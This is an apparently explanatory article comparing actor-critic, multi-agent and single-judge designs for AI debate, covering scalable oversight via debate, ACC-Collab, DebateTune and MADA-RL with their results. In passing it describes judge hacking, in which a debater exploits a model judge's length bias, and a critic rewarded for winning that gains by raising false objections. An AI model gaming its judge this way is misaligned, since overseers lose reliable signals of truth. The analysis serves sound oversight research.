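# Actor-critic and multi-agent designs for AI debate, compared with a single model as judge

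## What the roles are and what is being compared

AI debate is a family of methods in which language models argue against one another or criticise one another's answers. Often a judge, either a person or another model, gives a verdict on the exchange. Interest in these methods comes largely from the difficulty of supervising models. As models take on harder work, the people who check it find it harder to tell a good answer from a bad one that reads well. A second model that looks for flaws might help them, but its criticisms might also read well and be hard to check.

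Researchers have divided the work among models in several ways. Some train one model to answer and another to comment. Others use a team of models to prepare one side's speeches, or split the judging among several models. The terms come from school and university debating, AI safety and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the same word can mean different things in each field.

### How a competitive debate works

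A competitive debate starts from a motion, a statement that one side supports and the other opposes, such as "City centres should ban private cars". *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sorts motions into three kinds: motions of fact make a testable claim, motions of value pass a judgement, and motions of policy propose an action, as the car ban does. Debaters rarely choose their side. Students at American school tournaments will probably argue both sides of the topic in a single tournament, according to *Judging Debate*, the National Speech & Debate Association's guide for judges.

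Formats vary a good deal. Under WSDC's *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025), which govern the World Schools Debating Championships, two teams of three give eight-minute speeches and then a four-minute reply each. University debaters at the world championships compete in four teams of two, with two teams on each side. Zhang and colleagues reduce all this to three stages, which are enough for following the experiments with language models:

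- In the constructive speech, each side sets out its case. The side for the car ban would define "ban" (are delivery vans exempt?), propose a standard for judging the policy, such as cleaner air, and give its arguments and evidence.
- In the rebuttal, each side attacks what the other has said. Opponents of the ban might ask how disabled residents are to reach a doctor.
- In the summary, each side weighs up the clash and explains why it has won.

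Speaking order matters because no one answers the last speaker. Zhang and colleagues have the supporting side open the rebuttals and the opposing side open the summaries, and they hide each side's constructive speech from the other until both have finished. The *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), a human tournament, adds a further safeguard by forbidding new arguments in the speech that closes each side's case.

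At the end, the judge decides which side argued better. WUDC asks judges to think as an "ordinary intelligent voter", someone well informed but without specialist knowledge, who has no settled view on the motion and does not fall for fallacies. Under the manual, style counts only as a way of getting reasons across, so a stylish sentence that gives no reason gets no credit. This is still not a test of truth, because judges keep to the material that the debaters present unless it plainly contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. A wrong figure for how many shoppers arrive by car can therefore help a side win if the other side doesn't challenge it. The same team may also win arguing for the ban in the morning and against it in the afternoon, and both verdicts can be correct about which side argued better even though they can't both be right about what a city should do.

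### Three uses of the word "debate"

In deliberative debate, several models, often copies of the same one, try to improve an answer. Each answers the question, reads the others' reasoning and revises. Asked how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16, for example, two copies might answer six and a third seven, having counted 15 as a prime. The third may drop the 15 after reading the other lists, but the other two may instead add it, which is one way the method fails. No model wins or loses, and researchers measure success by comparing the final answer with an answer key.

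The literature usually calls this multi-agent debate, but uses the term loosely. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. One early paper has the models arrive at a common answer, while another does not require consensus. A single judge makes the final decision in 38.4% of the designs counted in the survey. Some of these designs also assign the models opposing positions, which makes them judged debates even though they are called multi-agent debate. According to the survey, models that each do a separate part of a job and pass the results along are not debating. A team that researches, drafts and polishes the speeches for one side of a motion may therefore take part in a debate, but its internal work is not necessarily a debate.

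Judged debate, by contrast, is meant to let a weaker judge reach a true answer with the help of stronger debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training pushes each model to raise its own chance of winning this zero-sum game. After training, developers can ask for the answer without running a debate.

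Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting primes. In a small example, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, and Bob disputes it. The judge can test a single number but will not go through the whole range. So Alice has to split her claim in two, say four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16, and Bob points to the false upper half. Alice splits that into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob points to the second group, and after two more splits Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. Before that, the judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up to the count being split. If Alice had said six, she could have made every split truthfully, and Bob would have had no false half to point to. Each doubling of the range adds only one split, so a false count of the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would be exposed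 after a hundred splits.

The same point has a general form in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they need. Let H be a judge that can carry out only quick checks, where "quick" means that the time grows as a polynomial in the size of the question q. If one model offers a statement x and H checks it, H can confirm answers for which some x satisfies H(q, x) = 1. This is the class NP, the problems with solutions that are easy to check. If an opponent may reply with y, the condition becomes

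∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

or in words, there is a statement that survives every possible reply. With a polynomial number of alternating turns, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

That result assumes perfect play, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. For people and language models, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say must be tested in each setting. Their one experiment used images rather than language. Two agents revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, each trying to convince it of a different digit, and with six pixels the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This is encouraging, but the agents could reveal only real pixels, while debaters who use language can make false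 statements.

Competitive debate is the third use and, unlike the other two, has no answer key. Researchers can count votes or compute a ranking from wins and losses, but nobody can mark "City centres should ban private cars" as correct. An experiment on motions can show that a system persuades its judges, but researchers need questions with known answers, like the one about primes, to learn whether its debates also lead judges to the truth.

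### Actors and critics

The term "actor-critic" comes from reinforcement learning and long predates language models. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates a value, which is a number representing the total reward to expect from the current situation. The actor then adjusts its choices using the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the critic predicted.

This arrangement applies directly to one common way of training language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the language model as the actor and each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. A separate reward signal scores the finished response, and a small component attached to the model, the value head, acts as the critic by predicting that score. Suppose a right answer to the question about primes scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the critic predicts 0.7. A right answer then scores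 0.3 above the prediction, so training makes it slightly more likely. A wrong answer scores 0.7 below it, so training discourages it more strongly. The prediction makes learning steadier, but it is only a number, and the actor never reads it.

In most work on debate, the critic writes text. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) falls between the two senses of the term. It keeps the theory of value estimation but trains a critic to describe in words the likely results of an action, and to use that description to explain why the action was good or bad. Unlike a score of 0.3, an explanation can include what the actor should change. In other papers, which borrow little more than the names, the actor answers, the critic comments, and the actor revises after reading the comment. This lets the actor follow good advice, but a mistaken comment can also lead it to abandon a right answer.

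A critic's comments depend heavily on whether and how its developers trained it. *ACC-Debate* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the first version of a method now known as ACC-Collab, trains its critic to write comments that make the actor's final answer more likely to be correct, so the two succeed or fail together. If the actor's answer is already correct, this critic does best not to challenge it.

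A critic rewarded for winning has different incentives. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives the first debater a reward of p and the second debater, the critic, a reward of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the judge accepts the first debater's case. The rewards add up to one rather than zero, but this doesn't change how either debater should play. Even when the answer of six is correct, the critic gains by raising doubt about it. Honest criticism therefore depends on the judge rejecting false objections often enough that raising them doesn't increase the critic's reward.

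To train a helpful critic, Estornell and colleagues need to know the correct answer to each training question so they can tell which comments helped. A critic that trains on a judge's verdicts needs no answer key, so developers can use it on questions whose answers people can't check, which are the questions judged debate was proposed for. The drawback is that the critic's reward is no longer directly linked to the truth.

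Some critics are not trained for the role. In Agent4Debate, built by Zhang and colleagues, a component called the Reviewer reads each draft speech and suggests changes until it approves the draft. The Reviewer is an ordinary language model instructed to check such things as the argument's structure, the evidence and whether a rebuttal contradicts the team's own case. It receives no reward based on whether its suggestions improve the speech. When such a team does well, the reason may be the criticism, the extra drafts or the underlying model, and separating their effects requires further experiments.

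### A language model as judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many experiments use a language model instead. The simplest design is a single-model judge, in which one model receives the speeches or answers and written criteria, then returns a winner or a score, sometimes with reasons. Developers may use these verdicts to compare finished systems. They may also use them as the reward in training, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

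Three biases of such judges matter for debate. Position bias is a tendency to favour text because of where it appears, for example the first of two answers. The usual test is to swap the answers and ask again, since a sound judge should pick the same answer both times. Swapping is harder with a whole debate, because a rebuttal makes no sense before the speech it rebuts. Length bias is a preference for longer text even when the extra words add nothing. Self-preference bias is a tendency for a judge to rate its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. Researchers also worry about this bias when the judge and debater are different but related models.

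Repeating the verdict does not remove any of these biases. Averaging three readings by the same model reduces some of its random variation but leaves a consistent bias towards longer speeches. Training makes the problem worse, because a debater rewarded by a judge with a length bias can learn to write at length. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward signal while its real performance stalls or falls. When the signal is a judge's verdict, this is called judge hacking.

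### Two comparisons

Papers in this field often report that a system with several roles did better than a single model, but the single model may have been doing either of two different jobs.

In one comparison, the single model is the arguer. A team of four models writes the speeches for the car ban, a single model writes the speeches against it, and the same judge hears both. Alternatively, an actor and a critic work together on the question about primes, and researchers compare their final answer with a single model's. In both cases, the researchers are measuring the quality of the speeches or answers. The comparison is fair only if the single model had a similar amount of computation, since four models that draft and redraft use far more than one model that writes a speech once.

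In the other comparison, the single model is the judge. It rates an answer or a speech unaided, as when researchers have a model score the speeches of Project Debater, a debating system from before the current generation of language models. Researchers compare it with an arrangement that divides the work of assessment, such as a panel of models that votes or a judge who hears a critic before deciding. A related baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge for one answer and nobody replies. This comparison concerns the verdicts, so researchers need a standard to check them against, such as the true number of primes or, for a motion, the votes of experienced human judges.

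Success in one comparison does not imply success in the other. A team may write better speeches than any single model without making its judge better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, and may even make the judge worse at it if the team improved only the speeches' polish. A single-model judge's verdict that the team beat the lone debater is also only as reliable as that judge. If the team's speeches were longer, length bias alone might have produced the verdict.

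## ACC-Collab: an actor and a critic trained together

*ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025) trains the actor and the critic as partners, so the critic is rewarded only when the actor's final answer is correct. Estornell and colleagues first called the method ACC-Debate, but it has no judge and no assigned sides. It is a form of deliberative debate in which the two models have different jobs.

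Earlier systems of this kind mostly used models as released. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, copies of one model, without further training, almost always converge on a single answer, which tends to be more accurate than their initial answers. Estornell and colleagues asked whether training models to help one another would produce a better team.

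### The exchange

For example, the actor might be asked how many primes there are from 1 to 16. In round 0 it answers alone, perhaps saying seven. The critic reads the question and the answer and writes a comment. In round 1 the actor sees the question, its earlier answer and the comment, and writes a new answer, which the critic also comments on. The experiments run for five rounds, numbered 0 to 4. Only the actor's answer in round 4 is scored, so the critic's comment on that answer has no effect on the score.

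Let x be the question, y the correct answer, and aₜ and cₜ what the actor and the critic write in round t. Then a₀ depends only on x, each cₜ depends on x and aₜ, and each later aₜ depends on x, aₜ₋₁ and cₜ₋₁.

On yes-no questions about a passage, ACC-Collab prompts the critic to improve the response "by briefly providing some additional details my original response may have missed", but does not prompt it to look for mistakes. The actor's prompt presents the earlier texts as answers from several people and instructs the actor to consider them before giving its own.

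### One objective for two models

Both models have the same objective, which is to maximise

Pr[answer(a₄) = y],

the probability that the answer extracted from the actor's final text is the correct one.

Training the two models simultaneously is awkward because the value of a comment depends on what the actor does with it, and the best way for the actor to use comments depends on what the critic tends to write. Estornell and colleagues compare this to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. They train the models in turn, first holding the actor fixed while they train the critic to write comments that lead that actor to the right answer. Then they hold the new critic fixed and train the actor to make the best use of its comments. One pass through both steps produces ACC-Collab, and a second produces ACC-Collab+.

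There is a further difficulty, since most of what the models write comes well before the final answer. A comment in round 1 may be helpful even though the actor still gets the answer wrong in round 4 for some other reason. So Estornell and colleagues define a partial-trajectory reward for any text z that either model writes along the way:

r(z, x, y) = Pr[answer(a₄) = y | x, z].

This is the probability that the conversation will end at the correct answer, given that it has just reached z. A critic in the reinforcement-learning sense would predict this number. In ACC-Collab, the training procedure estimates it by simulation, and the model called the critic writes only text.

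Estornell and colleagues call the simulation a one-step roll-out. Starting from z, they run one more round of the exchange several times and average the accuracy. For example, if the critic has written "15 is 3 times 5, so check your list" and the actor then gives the correct answer, six, in eight of ten tries, the comment gets an estimated reward of 0.8. This takes little compute, but it covers only the next round, whereas r is defined by the final round. A comment that helps two rounds later may therefore get too little credit. They mention training a separate model to predict r as the alternative and leave it for future work.

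### Guiding responses towards and away from the answer

The obvious way to use these scores, sampling many responses and training the models to prefer the best to the worst, works poorly when a model is bad at the task, because it rarely produces good responses. Even when it does, the method takes a lot of computation.

Estornell and colleagues put the answer in the prompt instead. At a given point in the conversation, they collect a natural response, written under the ordinary prompt, and two guided ones. The prompt for the first guided response supplies the correct answer as a target, and the prompt for the second supplies a wrong answer. A guided actor has to justify the target, and a guided critic has to give details showing why the target is correct. In their conference slides, Estornell and colleagues call the guided responses "hinted" and "anti-hinted".

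ACC-Collab then compares the estimated rewards. The gain from guiding towards the answer is the reward of the hinted response minus that of the natural one, and the loss from guiding away is the reward of the natural response minus that of the anti-hinted one. If the gain is at least a threshold ε, the hinted and natural responses form a training pair, with the hinted one preferred. If the loss is at least ε, the natural and anti-hinted responses form a pair, with the natural one preferred. If neither reaches ε, ACC-Collab discards the example.

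Say the natural response has a reward of 0.4, the hinted one 0.8 and the anti-hinted one 0.1, with a threshold of 0.2. The gain is 0.4 and the loss is 0.3, so both pairs qualify. The paper's formula doesn't specify what to do when both qualify, but its algorithm checks the gain first and checks the loss only if the gain doesn't meet the threshold, so only the pair in which the hinted response is preferred to the natural one goes into the data. The table adds two other cases with the same threshold.

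| Natural | Guided towards | Guided away | Pair kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Guided towards, preferred to natural |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Natural, preferred to guided away |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.85 | None |

The rule selects comments for their influence on the actor, so even a sound hinted comment that gives the right answer produces no pair if it has no effect on the actor.

The model is given the answer when it writes the hinted response, but it is then trained on that response with the hint removed from the conversation. It therefore learns to write unaided what it could previously write only when told the answer. This may teach it to work out answers that are within its ability, but it may also teach it to sound sure when it can't work out the answer.

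### Direct preference optimization

Estornell and colleagues train on the pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Before DPO, developers with pairs of preferred and rejected responses usually trained a separate reward model to predict the preferences. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, normally the language model's starting version.

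Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the reward model. If π is the model that solves this penalised problem and π_ref is the reference model, then the reward for a response must equal β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Two responses to the same prompt share the extra term, so it cancels when one compares them. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, this leaves a loss that training can minimise directly:

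L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ) ].

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs. Each log-ratio measures how much more likely the response has become since training began.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the hinted comment and halves that of the natural one. The number inside σ becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693), or about 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly affect the next update more than pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

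The corresponding formula in the ACC-Collab paper omits the logarithms on the ratios, the factor β and the minus sign. This is probably a notation error, since Estornell and colleagues describe the method as standard DPO and used an existing software library to train the models. They deliberately added a term that raises the probability of the preferred response itself, whereas DPO alone optimizes only the margin between the two responses.

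### What the training achieved

The experiments start from three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters. The five benchmarks all have known answers. BoolQ has about 12,000 yes-no questions on short passages, MMLU about 15,000 multiple-choice questions over many subjects, and BBH about 5,000 questions of mixed types. SciQ and ARC, with roughly 13,000 and 7,000 questions, are multiple-choice tests of science and reasoning. For each benchmark, Estornell and colleagues trained on one part and tested on another.

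Estornell and colleagues compared the pair with six baselines. Three involve no training: two copies of a model that read each other's answers, four copies that do the same, and a version in which the copies take on different personas. The other three are ordinary supervised fine-tuning, DebateGPT and DebateTune. They describe DebateGPT as using debates between models to produce better training data for one model that answers on its own. DebateTune comes from work on contested topics. The table gives accuracy in per cent after five rounds of exchange, and its "best baseline" column gives the highest score among the six.

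| Model | Benchmark | Two untrained copies | Best baseline | ACC-Collab | ACC-Collab+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | BoolQ | 81.2 | 81.5 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| | MMLU | 62.0 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 68.3 |
| | BBH | 50.8 | 55.2 | 59.3 | 57.4 |
| | SciQ | 92.5 | 93.2 | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| | ARC | 87.4 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Mistral | BoolQ | 80.1 | 84.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| | MMLU | 57.0 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 67.2 |
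| | BBH | 42.8 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| | SciQ | 85.6 | 87.1 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| | ARC | 82.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| Gemma-2 | BoolQ | 75.0 | 81.2 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| | MMLU | 58.0 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| | BBH | 45.4 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 47.5 |
| | SciQ | 90.3 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| | ARC | 84.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

After one pass of training, the pair beats the best baseline in 13 of the 15 cases, though some of the margins are tiny. On ARC, it leads by 0.2 points with Llama-3 and 0.1 with Gemma-2, less than the uncertainty Estornell and colleagues report for those scores. On BoolQ, it beats every alternative by more than seven points with Llama-3, which is hard to attribute to chance.

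The clear failure is Gemma-2 on MMLU, where accuracy drops from 58% to 51% and a second pass recovers only part of the loss. Accuracy was 51.9% when Estornell and colleagues paired the trained actor with an untrained critic, and 56.6% when they paired an untrained actor with the trained critic, so the actor's training seems to have caused most of the drop. The hints are one possible cause, because MMLU requires a good deal of knowledge that a two-billion-parameter model may not have, and practice at justifying answers it cannot derive might make the model worse. The same model improved by nine points on BoolQ, where the passage supplies the facts. This explanation is a guess that the results don't test.

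The second pass also has mixed results. It lowers accuracy in six of the 15 cases, and leaves Llama-3 slightly worse on ARC than two untrained copies. With Mistral it always helps, by as much as eight points on BBH. Estornell and colleagues hold out a separate set of questions to check whether more training is doing harm, which is sensible but works only when the correct answers are known.

ACC-Collab also examines whether the reasoning improved along with the answers. For each team, GPT-4o judged the reasoning steps in a sample of 500 conversations that had ended in a correct answer. With Llama-3 on BoolQ, the share of correct reasoning rose from 79.4% to 89.4% after one training pass. With Mistral on BBH it rose from 53.8% to 81.8%, but with Llama-3 on BBH it fell from 61.0% to 57.5%, and to 51.9% after a second pass, even though the final answers had become more accurate than those of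 untrained copies. Because the sample excludes conversations that ended in a wrong answer, the figures give little indication of how often a fluent but mistaken comment leads to one. They also depend on GPT-4o judging the reasoning correctly, and there was no answer key to check its judgments against.

### How much of the gain comes from the conversation

The pair could do better because the critic gives good advice or simply because training has made the actor better at answering questions. Estornell and colleagues tried to separate these by training both models and then replacing one of them with its untrained version. The results for Llama-3 on BoolQ were as follows:

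- two untrained copies reading each other's answers: 81.2%
- an untrained actor with the trained critic: 83.4%
- the trained actor with an untrained critic: 86.7%
- both trained: 88.7%

Most of the improvement remains without the trained critic, but the critic seems to contribute, since it adds about two points whether or not the actor is trained. The first figure is an imperfect baseline because it comes from two untrained copies in the same role, both answering the question. The natural comparison would have been an untrained actor with an untrained critic. Without it, one can't tell how much the division of roles contributes by itself.

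Training only the actor gives better results than training only the critic in nine of the 15 cases, worse results in five and the same in one. For Mistral, training only the critic works better on MMLU, BBH and ARC. Training both isn't always better than training one. On ARC, Llama-3's trained actor reaches 88.5% with an untrained critic and 88.1% with the trained one, though that difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

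In round 0, before the actor had read any comments, the trained actors were already ahead of the baselines on BoolQ. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), which trains pairs of models on school mathematics problems, treats accuracy before the exchange as a measure of reasoning and accuracy after it as a measure of coordination. Accuracy after the exchange is hard to interpret by itself, since a model that starts higher will tend to finish higher. Estornell and colleagues therefore also calculate the relative improvement from round 0 to round 4, so that a rise from 80% to 84% counts as 5%. Averaged over the five benchmarks, ACC-Collab+ improves more during the conversation than any other method, for each of the three base models. Training seems to have produced both an actor that answers better alone and a pair that gains more from conversation.

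*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of why collaborative debate should help even when both models start from the same base. Whoever makes the final decision can always ignore the messages, so an ideal decision-maker never does worse for having received them. The paper also claims that the expected error strictly falls whenever the messages carry information about the true answer that the decision-maker lacked, which seems slightly too strong. If an ideal reader is 90% sure of an answer, and a comment moves this to 85% half the time and 95% the other half, the comment carries information but the reader gives the same answer as before and is wrong just as often. A comment can reduce errors only if it can change the answer, which is roughly what ACC-Collab's threshold rule checks for.

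The guarantee that messages do no harm holds for an ideal reader but not for an actual language model, which can't be relied on to ignore a bad comment.

Four untrained copies over five rounds write 20 responses to a question, while the actor and critic write ten. The trained pair still does better in most cases, so its advantage doesn't come from producing more text when answering. However, none of the baselines is a single model that spends the same computation on repeated attempts at the question.

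### Critics that agree too readily

Estornell and colleagues read what the critics wrote and found that untrained critics tended to approve of whatever the actor had said. After training, the critics disagreed more often and gave more detailed reasons. The actor's answers became more accurate, but its writing style showed no comparable change.

In one ACC-Collab example, the actor reads a passage on New York's gun laws and wrongly concludes that a non-resident cannot bring a handgun into the state. The untrained critic calls this "mostly correct" and adds advice about local restrictions. The trained critic points out that, under the laws in the passage, people may transport a lawful firearm through New York, so a handgun can enter the state in transit. In an example from the slides, about how plants might adapt to the decline of honey bees, the untrained critic again agrees with a wrong answer,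 while the trained critic explains the error and gives evidence for another option.

Some of this agreeableness may come from the prompt. It asks for additional details, so an assistant will naturally supply them, and "Your response is correct. I'd add..." is a reasonable way to begin. A prompt that asked directly for errors might have made the untrained critics more willing to object, but it might also have made them object to correct answers. The experiments compare the critics before and after training under the same kind of prompt, so they show that training changed the behaviour, but not how much a better prompt would have achieved with less effort.

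The trained critic disagrees more, but in the nine examples in the paper's appendix its reasons are often poor, even when it pushes in the right direction. One question is about a classic psychology experiment by Aronson and Mills, who found that people rated a group as more interesting after a severe initiation. The actor answers that they rated it less interesting. The trained critic correctly argues for more, but attributes the result to solidarity among people who suffer together. Aronson and Mills instead proposed that people who endure something unpleasant to join a group persuade themselves it was worth it. In another example, about a series of swapped presents, the critic claims that Gertrude got a brown present from Dave before she swapped with Alice, and concludes that she may still have it, even though on its own account she would have given it to Alice. In two of the nine examples,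 on zygotes and metamorphic rocks, the trained critic still endorses the actor's wrong answer.

The wording of several of these comments also resembles the guided prompts. One offers details "to support the fact that the correct answer is D", which closely follows the instruction given to critics that have been told the answer. This fits the worry that hints teach the critic to sound confident even when it cannot identify the correct answer.

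In all nine examples the actor starts out wrong, so they do not show how the critic responds to right answers, which would help in judging how far to trust it. The shared objective should discourage the critic from attacking right answers, but the reported accuracies are net figures. A gain of two points could mean that the critic led the actor to correct two wrong answers in every hundred and abandon no right ones, or to correct ten and abandon eight.

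Later work still treats easy agreement between models as an open problem. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) adds two components, trained by reinforcement learning, to reduce what it calls blind conformity. One selects which peers each model reads, and the other adjusts how the model responds to them. *MADA-RL* (2026) instead changes the critic's reward, so that the critic earns the most for being right on questions that the models answering first usually get wrong.

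### From known answers to contested motions

ACC-Collab depends on a known answer at three points. It steers the hinted response towards the correct answer and the anti-hinted response towards one known to be wrong, and it scores the roll-outs against the correct answer. For "City centres should ban private cars", no answer is known to be correct or wrong. A developer could steer one response in favour of the ban and another against it, but would have no grounds for preferring either.

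The obvious substitute for y is a judge's verdict, so that r becomes the probability that the judge will vote for the speech. The rest of the procedure would stay the same, and the critic would be trained to suggest whatever revisions win votes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trains opposing debaters to win, though the questions they debate are about a text and do have answers.

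Another substitute is agreement among the models. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* applies reinforcement learning to debates between models, using their consensus instead of outside supervision to guide the training. *Debate, Train, Evolve*, by Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, also trains a single model on records of debates, without using correct answers. This is reasonable for arithmetic, where mistakes tend to vary and the right answer is the one that several attempts share. On the car ban, agreement among copies of a model would mostly show which way the model leans. Rewarding consensus would also reward the agreeableness that ACC-Collab's training was reducing.

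DebateTune, one of the baselines, trains a model on contested topics without trying to define a correct answer. In *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 710 topics, such as whether organ donation should be mandatory, and used 630 of them for training. A model wrote several one-sentence arguments for each side of each topic. Two copies of ChatGPT then debated an argument, one defending it and the other looking for flaws. After two rounds, the defender wrote a final statement that took the objections into account. Li and colleagues trained a single model on these final statements for both sides of the topics.

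DebateTune's debates have no judge and no winner, so Estornell and colleagues' description of it as training models to win debates isn't quite right. Li and colleagues wanted a model that would argue whichever side a user asked for, without drifting to the middle. To measure this, they asked GPT-4 to estimate how much of each statement supported the topic and how much opposed it, without telling it which side the statement was meant to support. Their seven-billion-parameter model kept to its side in 96.9% of cases, compared with 84.8% for Vicuna, a similar model without this training.

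Training on the same topics with statements written in one go, without debate, gave 87.9%. One round of debate raised this to 95.2%, two rounds gave the 96.9%, and a third added nothing. When judging general quality, GPT-4 also preferred the statements from debates. So exposure to an opponent can improve training material for contested motions, even when they have no correct answer.

The score measures loyalty to a side, though, so a speech full of invented figures in favour of the car ban could get full marks. Li and colleagues noticed that Alpaca, an older and weaker model, scored 91.0% largely by repeating the argument it had received and adding little. DebateTune did poorly as a baseline for ACC-Collab, scoring 77.5% on BoolQ with Llama-3, below the two untrained copies. This is unsurprising, because practice at defending an assigned side does not obviously help a model find out whether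 the answer is yes or no.

Estornell and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. They tested mainly question answering, they don't know whether a trained pair would work on an unfamiliar kind of task, and their largest model has eight billion parameters. A critic trained on BoolQ has learned to comment on short answers about short passages, and the results don't show that it could assess an eight-minute speech.

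A critic trained this way might still help with the factual claims in motions, such as how many shoppers arrive by car, since many of these have answers it could learn to check. A team preparing a speech could use it to check evidence and use something else to weigh values, although the transfer from benchmark questions to claims in a speech would need its own test. The finding about agreeable critics applies more directly. Agent4Debate's Reviewer is also untrained and may approve drafts too readily, though the problem could be smaller there because its instructions, unlike those for ACC-Collab's critic, list particular faults to look for. One test would be to plant errors in the drafts and count how many the Reviewer lets through.

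## MADA-RL, and one model given the same compute

*MADA-RL* trains its critics by a different rule from ACC-Collab's, but neither compares its method with a single model given the same compute. Filling that gap requires evidence of how much a group gains just from making several attempts, and how well one model does with all the compute the group uses.

### Critics that answer for themselves

In MADA-RL, three generators answer a mathematics problem separately. Three critics then read the problem and all three answers, and each writes a new answer. If there is another round, the critics read one another's answers and try again. Nothing the critics write goes back to the generators, so unlike ACC-Collab's critic, they don't act as advisers. Their answers count as the team's, and the team's score is the critics' average accuracy in the last round.

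The paper makes "no claim of explicit argumentation or persuasion between agents". A critic could do well by solving the problem again and ignoring what the generators wrote.

All six models start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several responses to one prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. For the critics, MADA-RL replaces that average with a measure of the generators' performance.

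Let c be 1 if the critic's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let ℓ be a term between −0.5 and 0.5 that favours short correct answers. The critic's reward is 2c + ℓ. If g is the share of generators that answered the same problem correctly, the critic's credit is

A = 2c + ℓ − 2g = 2(c − g) + ℓ.

The paper calls A the counterfactual advantage, because it compares the critic's result with what the generators achieved without it. Suppose the problem is to count the primes from 1 to 16, and one generator in three correctly answers six. Leaving length aside, a critic that answers six receives 2(1 − ⅓), or about 1.33, and a critic that answers seven receives about −0.67. The other cases follow in the same way:

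| Generators correct | Credit if the critic is correct | Credit if the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | −2 |

The critic's reward is highest when it is right and every generator is wrong, and lowest when it is wrong and every generator is right, but the gap between the two columns is always 2. In the basic theory of training by reward, subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on the model's own response changes how noisy the learning is, but not its average direction. So the formula probably gives critics less extra incentive on hard problems than it appears to. The formula differs from the usual form of GRPO, which also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, but the paper doesn't analyse how this difference affects the noise.

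The experiment doesn't settle the matter either. The team reached 41.1% with critics trained with the ordinary GRPO rule and 41.9% with critics trained with the counterfactual advantage, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.095).

### Where MADA-RL's gain comes from

The 41.9% is an average over five benchmarks of competition and university mathematics, each run ten times. Six untrained copies of the same model, in the same roles, scored 39.9%. The average gain of two points is reliable (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.0), but the gain on the AIME 2025 competition benchmark was only 0.4 points, well within the error.

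STILL-3 and DeepScaleR, versions of the same base model that other developers had trained more heavily, did better in the same roles, scoring 43.1% and 44.3%. MADA-RL retrained both models with adapters only, and their scores fell to 41.3% and 40.5%. The method therefore takes little compute to train for the accuracy it gives, but it does not produce the most accurate team.

Training hardly improved the first answers, with a trained generator alone averaging 36.7% and the untrained model 36.1%. The second round added 5.2 points for the trained team and 3.8 for the untrained copies. *MADA-RL* attributes the larger gain to critics learning to correct mistakes, and reports in support that the trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of problems, compared with 18.5% for the untrained copies. This figure leaves out the problems on which critics replaced a correct consensus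 with a wrong answer. It also depends on how many mistakes there are to correct. The most accurate team, DeepScaleR, had the lowest rate, at 16.9%.

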